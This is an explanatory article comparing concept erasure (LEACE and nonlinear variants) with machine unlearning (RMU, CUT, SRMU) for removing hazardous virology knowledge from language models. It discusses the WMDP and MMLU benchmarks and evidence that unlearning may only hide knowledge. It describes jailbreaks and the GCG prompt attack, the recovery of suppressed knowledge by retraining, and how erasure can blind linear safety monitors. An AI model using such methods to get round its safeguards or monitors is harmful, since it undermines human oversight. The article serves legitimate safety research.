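# Concept erasure and machine unlearning: does removing a representation remove the knowledge?

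## Two ways of making a model forget

Concept erasure and machine unlearning are two families of methods for removing something from a machine-learning model after training. Concept erasure alters the internal vectors that a model computes for a given input, so that a chosen attribute of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, no longer shows up in them. Machine unlearning alters the model itself, so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. The two fields developed separately, erasure mainly in research on bias and unlearning in research on privacy. Both are now relevant to the newer problem of keeping language models from helping people do serious harm.

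Suppose a developer has a model that is good at general biology and wants a version that cannot help with one dangerous branch of virology, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily. One engineer tries editing the model's activations, and another tries retraining its weights.

### What each engineer changes

A language model splits text into tokens (pieces about the size of a short word), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and recombines the vectors and passes the result to the next. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that the layers multiply by are called weights. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file on disk and stay the same whatever a user types. The vectors that the layers produce are called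 activations, or representations. They differ for every input and exist only while the model is running.

The engineer who edits activations runs two sets of passages through the model, one about dangerous virology and one about other things, and records the vectors at some layer. She then finds the part of the vectors that separates the two sets and adds a small computation that removes it before the next layer. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the best-known method of this kind, describes erasure as limiting a model's use of a concept "without finetuning or inspecting its parameters", that is, its weights. Because the weights don't change, deleting the added computation restores the original model. The engineer has erased a label ("this passage concerns dangerous virology"), but it isn't obvious that she has erased the virology itself.

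She checks her work by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some piece of information from the activations. A linear probe bases its prediction only on a weighted sum of the activations. If no linear probe can predict that information better than a constant guess, the activations are called linearly guarded. A nonlinear probe, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways, may still succeed.

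Her colleague fine-tunes the model. He continues its training on a smaller, chosen body of data, adjusting the weights slightly at each step. The forget set holds the material whose influence he wants to remove, and the retain set holds material on which the model should perform as well as before. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes the aim of unlearning as eliminating the influence of the forget set while preserving accuracy on the retain set, without retraining the model from scratch. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, made a forget set from PubMed research papers and used Wikipedia text as the retain set.

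Fine-tuning produces a new file of weights, with no added part to switch off. It may be more thorough than erasure, but it doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge. It may have overwritten the weights that encoded the virology, or it may have disturbed a few layers so that the virology, still encoded in the others, no longer reaches the output. Someone who only questions the model could get the same answers in both cases.

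### WMDP and MMLU

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge use two multiple-choice tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures the hazardous knowledge a model should lose, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures the general knowledge it should keep.

Li and colleagues built WMDP from 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take, and wrote questions the attacker would face at those steps. For biology, the steps go from choosing an agent to designing, building and testing it.

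Testing weapons knowledge directly would itself be hazardous, so the questions cover precursors, components or close neighbours of the dangerous material. For instance, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new viruses. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts screened the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive material, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls.

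To check whether the public questions are a good proxy, the team kept 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish as a private test. One model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions measure something related to the sensitive knowledge they stand in for, though the evidence comes from one model and a small set of questions.

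MMLU is older and much broader. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and the team estimated that experts would get about 89.8%. The subjects include virology and computer security, so the test also gives some idea of how much unlearning damages knowledge of legitimate neighbouring fields.

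On both tests, guessing scores 25% on average, because each question has four options and one right answer. On the 1,273 biology questions, a pure guesser would score within about 2.4 percentage points of that 95% of the time, so a score of 31% is evidence of knowledge but 27% is not. A score far below 25% would also be odd, because consistently missing the right answer can require information about which answer is right.

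The two tests have to be used together because a model with scrambled weights would score 25% on both WMDP and MMLU, which wouldn't count as unlearning. The developer hopes the WMDP score will fall to about 25% while the MMLU score barely changes.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, whereas a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Inferring missing knowledge from a low score is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with. The inference is much less secure when a score falls to 25% after unlearning, because the engineer has just optimised the model to stop producing such answers.

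### Erasure and the problem of bias

Concept erasure goes back to word embeddings, which assign each word a vector so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic, applied to an embedding trained on Google News articles, produced the analogy in the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Much of the gender bias lay along a few directions in the space. They removed the component along those directions from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and kept it in words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother".

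According to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), Gonen and Goldberg had shown in 2019 that such methods only covered up the bias and that the information remained deep in the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues thought part of the problem was that people chose the directions by hand, since gender took up dozens to hundreds of directions in their experiments. Their procedure finds the directions automatically. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the directions that classifier used, trains a new one on what is left, and repeats.

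After 35 rounds on a set of strongly gendered words, the accuracy of a linear classifier had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, which is about chance. A small neural network trained on the same cleaned vectors still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The team had expected this, because they had promised protection only against linear classifiers. The result is an early and very clean example of information that a nonlinear classifier can recover after it has been hidden from linear ones. Belrose and colleagues later gave an exact formula for linear erasure and applied it to the activations at every layer of large language models.

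### Unlearning and the right to be forgotten

Cao and Yang named machine unlearning in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They started from the observation that deleting a record from a database does not delete what a system has computed from it. They gave three reasons why people might want to remove that as well. The first was privacy, and they cited the European ruling on the "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The second was security, since an attacker can plant bad examples in the training data of a malware detector. The third was usability. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search.

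Cao and Yang required that, after forgetting, the system run as if the data had never existed. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but slowly. For one malware detector, it took over a day to forget a single sample. They therefore rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget a sample, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and updates the model, which took less than a second for the same detector.

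The effect of particular training data cannot be neatly separated out of a large neural network, because each training step depends on the weights left by all the earlier steps, so researchers turned to approximation. *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes the usual goal as a model that emulates one retrained without the data, using a fraction of the computation, and cites the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as the main legal pressure behind that goal.

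The virology problem fits this tradition badly. Someone who withdraws consent can point to particular records, but dangerous virology is scattered through papers, textbooks and forum posts that no one has listed, and much of it is mixed with ordinary medicine. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) separates data-level unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, from concept-level unlearning, which targets a topic, and it classifies the work of Belrose and colleagues as concept-level. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. They are more doubtful about using it to control capabilities, partly because a model may be able to rebuild deleted chemistry knowledge from the harmless chemistry it still has.

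### Hidden or removed?

The WMDP paper brought the two lines of research together. In their survey of earlier work, Li and colleagues list Belrose and colleagues' erasure of gender among recent methods for erasing broad concepts, alongside attempts to make a model forget a fictional universe. Their own method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), draws on both lines by fine-tuning the weights so that hazardous text produces disrupted activations.

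They also used linear probes, the erasure researchers' tool, because low accuracy on questions might only mean that the model declines to answer. At every layer, they trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions to pick the right option from the unlearned models' activations, then tested them on the other half. Because the probes did only slightly better than chance, the paper concludes that RMU does not merely mask the information.

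A failed linear probe is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the gender experiment, the method was designed to make linear probes fail, and a slightly better classifier could still recover the information. Li and colleagues are less confident later in the paper, where they concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They report in an appendix that further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance. They considered this outside the threat they were addressing, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning last, just before deploying the model.

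When a model "forgets" something, the knowledge may be hidden or removed. It is hidden if the weights still encode it but it does not normally appear in what the model does, and removed if the weights no longer encode it. Nobody can tell which by simply inspecting the weights of a large model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore used very small networks, whose weights a person can read to see what they have learned. They trained these two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses (combinations of inputs that must all be true), then had them unlearn one clause.

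Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, stopped the networks from detecting the clause but left the weights that encoded it almost unchanged. Retraining on the clause restored it after a median of 7 passes through the data, and in 46% of runs it came back within 60 passes even when the retraining data contained only other clauses. Distillation, which trains a fresh network to imitate the old one on permitted data alone, produced networks with no resemblance to the original encoding. These networks could relearn the clause from examples of it, in a median of 17 passes, but never recovered it from the other clauses. Two-layer networks are far simpler than language models, but these results show that knowledge can be either hidden in the weights or removed from them while the network's behaviour is the same.

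There are five main positions on making large models forget. Proponents of erasure value it because they can prove that a stated class of probes will not find the attribute. Proponents of representation misdirection argue that it makes a model useless for the hazardous purpose while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Critics reply that the knowledge is still in the weights, and that modest retraining or a well-chosen attack can recover it. Some researchers accept this criticism of existing methods and try to build ones that still work when an attacker has the weights. Others would rather filter the data before training, so that the model never learns hazardous material such as virology.

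## The case for erasing a concept from activations

An engineer who erases a concept from a model's activations can prove that no linear probe, including those nobody has trained yet, will beat a constant guess on the edited activations. An engineer who fine-tunes the model instead can report that it scores 25% on WMDP, but has no theorem about what is left inside it. Advocates of erasure add that the edit changes the activations as little as possible and needs no retraining, only some averages over a labelled sample. Belrose and colleagues made this case in *LEACE*, named after their method, least-squares concept erasure.

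### Linear guardedness

A linear probe's score for an activation is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. A loss function assigns a penalty, called the loss, based on the score and the true label. Training the probe means choosing weights that make the average loss small. Activations linearly guard a label when no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant score. "Beating a constant guess" therefore means achieving a lower average loss.

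The definition covers every convex loss. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never larger than the average of the penalties for each score. Logistic loss and squared error, the usual choices for training linear probes, are convex.

Belrose and colleagues proved that activations guard a label in this sense exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the label, or equivalently, when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

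To prove one direction, suppose that virology passages and other passages have the same mean activation. Any linear probe then has the same average score, c, on both groups. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each group is at least what it would be if every passage in the group scored c. So a constant score of c does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the two means differ, a probe that scores activations along the difference between them can achieve a lower squared error than any constant score.

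With this result, an engineer can test a claim about infinitely many probes by computing two means and checking whether they match, without searching for a probe that might succeed.

### The LEACE map

Equal means are easy to get on their own. Replacing every activation with the same vector would do it, and would also destroy the model. LEACE looks for the smallest edit that works, and replaces each activation x with

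r(x) = x − W⁻¹ P W (x − μ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The vector μ is the mean activation over the whole sample, so x − μ is the activation's deviation from average. The matrix W whitens this deviation by rescaling and mixing the coordinates until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. (W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix, or a pseudo-inverse if they don't vary in some direction.) The projection P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along the covariance between activations and label. W⁻¹ converts that part back into the original units, and the formula subtracts it from x.

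When the label has two values, P keeps a single direction. The edit then moves each activation along the line joining the two class means. The whitening determines how far by using the other coordinates to estimate how much of the activation's position on that line is due to the label, and it leaves as much of the unrelated variation in place as possible.

LEACE has the smallest mean squared change of any affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector) that equalises the means. A non-affine edit could be smaller. EleutherAI's follow-up, *Free Form LEACE*, allows the edit to be any function of the activation.

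The method also takes little compute, because it calculates μ, W and P from the sample and no step uses gradient descent. According to *LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, it is orders of magnitude faster than older erasers, such as the procedure from *Null It Out*, which trains one classifier after another.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short online biographies labelled with the person's gender and profession. They used the language model BERT to turn each biography into a vector. After erasure, logistic probes for gender did no better than always guessing the more common gender. The accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its gender bias fell much more, with the typical gap between how often it recognised men and women in the same profession dropping from 0.198 to 0.084.

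### Concept scrubbing

If a label is erased at only one layer, later layers can reconstruct it. Belrose and colleagues addressed this with "concept scrubbing", which applies a LEACE map at every layer. The procedure runs labelled text through the model's embedding step, fits a map to the vectors about to enter the first layer, and applies it. It then passes the edited vectors through the first layer, fits a second map to the output, and continues in the same way through the remaining layers. The order matters because each map is fitted to activations that the earlier maps have already changed, so it removes any linear trace of the label that the previous layer has rebuilt.

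The experiment scrubbed part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the activations of LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models. It measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needed 0.69 bits before scrubbing and 1.73 after. Erasing random directions instead, as a control, left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, SAL, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 needed by a baseline that ignores context and uses only how common each token is.

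This works well as a scientific instrument. The control shows that deleting a few directions does no harm by itself, so the model must have been relying on the directions that carry part of speech. The result is much weaker as evidence that erasure "changes little else". LEACE minimises the distance each activation moves, but a small movement can have a large effect on behaviour. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia went from 0.62 bits to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of its context-free baseline. A model that had lost only its grammar should still be able to predict from how common each word is, so scrubbing probably damaged other things too. Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues ask for tests on much narrower ones that check whether behaviour changes in the expected way.

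### Four activations

A small example shows how much can survive a perfect linear erasure. Take a model whose activations have only two coordinates, and four equally likely inputs:

| Label | Activation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 0 | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 0 | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

Before the edit, the first coordinate reveals the label. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate has zero covariance with the label because its positive and negative values cancel. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them. LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. Both class means are now (0, 0), and the activations guard the label. A logistic probe trained on them gives every input a probability of 50%.

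The absolute value of the second coordinate still encodes the label. It is 2 for label 1 and 0.5 for label 0, so checking whether it exceeds 1 recovers every label. An ordinary neural network layer can do this with two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If the second coordinate is x, one unit receives x − 1 and the other receives −x − 1. Their outputs add up to 1 for label 1 and 0 for label 0. A later layer that contains these units therefore recovers the concept in linear form and can use it. The weights that produced the activations haven't changed.

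Scrubbing would help here because the next eraser would remove the rebuilt signal. But each layer of a language model performs nonlinear computation between erasers, and it can use the label during that computation.

Even a linear rule can beat a constant guess: the test "is the second coordinate greater than 1?" gets three of the four inputs right, while a constant guess gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Equal means rule out a perfect linear rule, since a threshold that fully separated the classes would make their means differ, but a nearly perfect rule is still possible. Suppose 99% of one class sits at 1 and the remaining 1% at −99, while all of the other class sits at 0. Both means are 0, yet with classes of equal size a threshold at 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time. The common paraphrase of the theorem, "no linear probe beats 50%", is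 therefore inaccurate. The theorem implies that a linear probe trained to its optimum in the usual way, on the data used to fit the eraser, gives the same output for every input.

A model can also recover the label without another nonlinear layer. Its final step computes one linear score per token from the last activation, and the token with the highest score is the most likely output. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that this step can recover a guarded concept, because picking the highest of three or more linear scores is not a linear operation. Some researchers had assumed it couldn't, since the scores themselves are linear. In the example, if one token's score is the second coordinate, another's is the negative of that coordinate, and a third's is fixed at 1, then one of the first two scores is highest whenever the label is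 1, and the third is highest whenever it is 0.

Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed this on the BERT biographies, using an earlier linear eraser. Classifiers with only four to eight outputs, trained deliberately to leak gender, recovered it completely. A language model has far more outputs, since it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The same mechanism may also explain why, in *LEACE*, the gender gap went back up from 0.084 to 0.158 when the team retrained the profession classifier on the erased biographies. That classifier chooses among 28 professions, and a proof about linear scores doesn't rule out its finding gender indirectly.

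### What the proof promises

The LEACE team proved that their method erases "all linearly-encoded information about a concept" from activations, as their LessWrong announcement says. This is much less than the mindwipe offered in the announcement's opening line, "Ever wanted to mindwipe an LLM?" The result covers only linear classifiers and one label, at the places in the model where an eraser has been applied. It doesn't imply that the model lacks the knowledge, and the paper doesn't claim this.

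The theorem also applies only to the sample used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE beyond that sample, using celebrity photographs that four image models had converted into vectors. They took 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and erased one attribute from each pair. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the images used to fit the eraser, linear probes always scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images of other people, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, because means estimated from a finite sample are slightly off. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

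The linear leak is minor, and a larger fitting sample would shrink it. The nonlinear leak is the same problem as in the four-point example, at full scale. It also means that a linear probe at chance on the fitting data shows only that the software ran correctly.

Erasing a concept can also remove information correlated with it, which limits the promise to change little else. He and colleagues took chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital and used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from the activations. A tube shows that a patient has already been treated, often for a collapsed lung, which was the condition they wanted to detect. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. After erasure, the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

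Any good linear score for a collapsed lung is higher on average for patients with tubes, because more of them have a collapsed lung. Linear guardedness by definition forbids that difference, so the score has to become worse or distorted. A small neural network lost far less, falling from 0.918 to 0.897, because it could use information that LEACE had hidden from linear detectors.

He and colleagues proved that the conflict is unavoidable when the label and the task are associated. No edit can equalise the means both over all patients and within each diagnosis and still keep a linear signal for the diagnosis. Their variant equalises the means only within each diagnosis. It brought the linear detector back to 0.865, but tubes remain predictable to the extent that the diagnosis predicts them.

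The virology engineer would have the same problem. Passages on dangerous virology are nearly all about viruses, so a linear score for "this is about viruses" is higher on average for them than for other passages. If she equalises the means, she also distorts that score for the vaccine researcher.

### Erasers for nonlinear probes

One could also build erasers that defeat nonlinear probes, but Belrose and colleagues deliberately did not try this. They conjecture that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without ruining the activations, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. Others have tried anyway, and the biographies show what is lost in the process.

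*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) requires the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, to be the same for both genders. In the four-point example, this would require removing the second coordinate too. The method searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which the two distributions nearly coincide. Reducing BERT's 768 dimensions to 150 lowered a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where always guessing the majority gets 53.5%. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies fell to 54.1%. The method worked best when LEACE first removed the strong linear signal.

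A low score from one nonlinear probe is still only evidence about that probe. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that some earlier nonlinear erasers failed because they computed a fixed set of nonlinear features from each activation and then did only linear erasure on those features. A probe that combines the features nonlinearly can still find the concept. The paper's method trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the activation and the label, which reaches zero only when the two are independent.

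In the newest attempt, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code plus the label. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code has lost only the label. On the BERT biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender prediction at about 56%. The method of Akbari and colleagues kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it was also trained on the professions.

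That is a large improvement, and it weakens the view that nonlinear erasure must do severe damage. The proof is weaker than the one for LEACE, however, because it describes a code that meets both conditions exactly, and training isn't guaranteed to produce one, as Simai and colleagues note. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is doubtful for gender and profession and plainly false for dangerous virology and the rest of virology. Simai and colleagues' method only partly resolves the choice they say practitioners face, between linear methods that are "provable but incomplete" and nonlinear ones that leave it unclear whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover.

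Knowing the true label when making the edit doesn't solve the problem either. In EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, the eraser looks up each input's label and subtracts the part of the activation that can be predicted from it. According to the post, this can increase the information a nonlinear probe can extract, because the edit itself depends on the label. He and colleagues saw this happen with a similar method that other researchers had proposed for medical images. A neural network given the diagnosis detected chest tubes better after the edit.

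### Where linear erasure is useful

Linear erasure is most valuable when the people using the vectors will fit linear models to them. For example, a company might publish vectors for job applicants on the understanding that recruiters will fit linear yes-or-no classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for a two-valued attribute and a two-way decision, such a classifier leaks no more about the attribute than the guarded vectors do, provided that its probabilities are rounded to two fixed values. In their experiments, which roughly agreed with this result, ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed very little about gender on new data. Erasure also leaves the original model unchanged, and the developer can remove the eraser if it causes problems.

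Erasing a concept is also a good way to find out whether a model uses it. Finding part of speech with a probe shows only that the information is present. The predictions got worse after scrubbing it, which shows that the model depended on it, and the random control makes that inference fairly safe. If the predictions had barely changed, it would have been harder to conclude that the model didn't use part of speech, since it might have used a nonlinear copy that the scrubbing missed.

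Erasure gives the engineer much less for the virology model. She can remove the linear signal that marks a passage as dangerous, which might disrupt whatever the model does with that signal. But removing it would also stop any linear monitor her company runs on the same activations from flagging dangerous conversations. The weights would still encode the facts and procedures, whereas her colleague's approach at least changes the weights.

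## The case for unlearning by disrupting representations

A model can use what it knows about virology only if its later layers can process the activations they receive from earlier ones. Representation misdirection disrupts this process by fine-tuning a few layers so that hazardous text produces activations the rest of the model can't use, while the activations for other text stay nearly the same. Supporters base their case on results. A short run of fine-tuning brings the model's WMDP score close to chance and lowers its MMLU score by only a point or two.

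### The two losses

RMU, the best-known version, uses two copies of the model, one frozen as a reference and one that the engineer trains. The engineer picks a fairly early layer and draws a random unit vector u, which stays fixed throughout the procedure. Training runs passages from the forget and retain sets through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce a combination of two losses. Let h be a token's activation at the chosen layer in the copy being trained, and h₀ the same token's activation at that layer in the frozen copy.

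forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous passages

retain loss = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of harmless passages

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss reaches zero only if every hazardous token has the same activation, c·u, whatever the token means. For the retain loss to reach zero, the activations on harmless tokens must stay the same as before. The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* says the activations on hazardous data "should be scrambled".

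The scale c sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues wanted a long vector because their experiments suggested that later layers process unusually large activations poorly. The retain weight α sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model's activations on harmless text. If α is too low, the model loses general ability, and if it is too high, the model barely unlearns anything. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used an α of 1,200 on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, with only 150 training steps of four passages each.

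The engineer updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Both losses depend only on activations at the chosen layer, so he doesn't have to run the later layers during training, which makes the method practical for large models.

The same three layers process both sets of passages, so training can lower both losses only by making those layers respond differently to each set. In effect, the layers learn to detect the topic and disrupt the representations when they detect it, without anyone having to specify which facts are dangerous.

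### From a "novice" direction to a random one

The first version of the WMDP paper used a related method with a more intuitive rationale, CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). To find a "novice" direction u, the team took the difference between the model's activations on prompts that cast it as a novice in a hazardous subject and its activations on prompts that cast it as an expert. CUT's forget loss then pushed each activation on hazardous text towards h₀ + c·u, the original activation shifted in that direction, as if to make the model process the text as a novice would.

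RMU replaces the novice direction with a random one and drops h₀ from the target. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues had come to think unlearning might depend on making the activations longer, not on any specific direction.

The two targets differ in whether they preserve the information. CUT's target contains the whole original activation, and subtracting the constant c·u recovers it. If a model reached this target, a linear probe trained at that layer would do exactly as well as before, because a constant shift only changes the probe's constant term. The later layers, however, would fail to use the information. This failure is likely because most current language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next computation. If the shift is ten times as long as the original activation, rescaling reduces the original content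 to about a tenth of its usual strength.

RMU's target is one fixed vector, so a model that reached it exactly would pass nothing to its later layers about the hazardous passage except that it was hazardous. This would disrupt the activations much more thoroughly, but it would not change anything the later layers' weights encode. In practice, training only approaches either target.

### The original results

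| Model | Stage | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Before CUT | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| | After CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| | Before RMU | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| | After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | Before CUT | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| | After CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |
| | Before RMU | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| | After RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |

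Li and colleagues reported these scores, in per cent, in 2024. The "before" scores differ slightly because they tested CUT on the first release of WMDP, which had 4,157 questions, and RMU on the shorter final version. RMU also worked on Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, whose biology score fell from 74.8% to 34.0% while its MMLU score fell from 68.2% to 67.1%.

Earlier unlearning methods did much worse. SCRUB, the best of the three that the team tried on Zephyr-7B, left the biology score at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%. It also cut Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade conversations, from 7.33 to 1.43, while RMU cut it only to 7.10. RMU's small effect on conversation is the strongest part of the case for misdirection, because a developer won't use a safeguard that ruins the product.

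The edit was also fairly specific to the subjects in the forget set. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage. After CUT, Zephyr's score on the WMDP chemistry questions fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%.

The method was much less precise on subjects close to the target. Zephyr's score on MMLU's college biology questions hardly changed after CUT (65.3% to 64.6%), but its score on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Yi-34B's score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. These questions cover legitimate, mostly introductory material. The loss barely shows in the overall MMLU score because virology is one of 57 subjects.

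Part of the reason is the retain set. Li and colleagues had assembled one from ordinary biology papers, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia text, because training on closely related material tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. With Wikipedia as the retain set, very little of the training helps preserve the model's knowledge of virology.

The same imprecision appeared when they used RMU to unlearn harmless subjects. Unlearning law lowered Zephyr's score on the targeted law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered the score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics was more precise, lowering the score on the targeted questions from 60.2% to 27.3% and the score on econometrics only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

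### The argument that this is removal

Li and colleagues contrast unlearning with refusal training, the standard safeguard. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so a user who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) gets the answer. They argue that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge to answer, even when jailbroken. They put this most strongly in their announcement on the Center for AI Safety website, where they wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

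Besides the low scores and the failed linear probes, their main evidence was an attack with GCG, an automated prompt search. GCG adds a string of tokens to a question and uses the model's gradients to repeatedly change them, to make the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. The team tested it on one biology question and one cybersecurity question that Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG broke the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The model unlearned with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

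This is a real difference from refusal training, but the test used only two questions and one attack. GCG could also have failed even if the knowledge was still there, because its search relies on gradients that pass through the layers unlearning disrupted. Other researchers later recovered much of what RMU had suppressed, using attacks adapted to it.

The argument is more persuasive in the setting Li and colleagues had in mind, where a company keeps the weights private and users see only the model's outputs. There, the developer mainly needs to know whether anything a user can type will produce the dangerous answer. Letting customers fine-tune the model through the company's servers doesn't change this, since the company can still apply unlearning after the fine-tuning. For open-weight models, Li and colleagues claim only that unlearning stops people from misusing the model as downloaded.

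Supporters also suggest that the company could address the loss of virology knowledge by serving the unlearned model to the public and giving vetted virologists and security professionals access to the original. This makes the imprecision tolerable for people with credentials, but a student with an innocent question about viruses would still get the damaged model.

### How it differs from erasure

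LEACE hides the label "dangerous virology" from linear probes but leaves most of the passages' other content in place. RMU does almost the opposite. It disrupts that other content and moves the dangerous passages to a distant point of their own, which should make the topic very easy for a probe to detect. The company could therefore still flag dangerous conversations with a linear monitor on the activations, a monitor that LEACE would have disabled.

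RMU edits the model's weights, and the disruption starts automatically when the topic comes up. But engineers can't prove a guarantee comparable to linear guardedness. Training lowers the forget loss on a sample of research papers, which doesn't guarantee the same disruption when a hazardous question appears in a chat or in another language.

The WMDP scores show some generalisation, because the team trained on papers and tested on multiple-choice questions. However, the biology papers included those that experts had used to write the questions, so the scores may overstate how well the method works on hazardous material outside those papers.

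### Refinements

One weakness of RMU is that its scale, c, is fixed. Activations tend to grow as they pass through the layers, so a value that disrupts early layers may be too small in later ones. Chen and colleagues describe an existing fix, Adaptive RMU, which sets c in proportion to the length of the activations. In their tests on Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biology score more than ordinary RMU did (25.3% vs. 28.8%), but it also lowered MMLU more (55.0% vs. 56.9%).

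Their own method, SRMU, is designed to be more selective about which activation coordinates it pushes. It compares the average activations on the forget set and the retain set and gives each coordinate an importance score between 0 and 1. In one version, the score is high when the coordinate is much larger on hazardous text. The method then draws a random sign for each coordinate and sets the target to c times the sign times the importance score. On Zephyr-7B, with Wikipedia text as the retain set, SRMU scored 28.5% on biology, 25.8% on cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU. RMU scored 28.8%, 28.0% and 56.9%, so the gain is small.

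Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set and the two share 20–30% of their vocabulary, which is the case the virology engineer cares about. But SRMU may be less selective than its name suggests. When a coordinate's importance is near zero, its target is near zero too, so the forget loss pushes that coordinate toward zero instead of leaving it alone.

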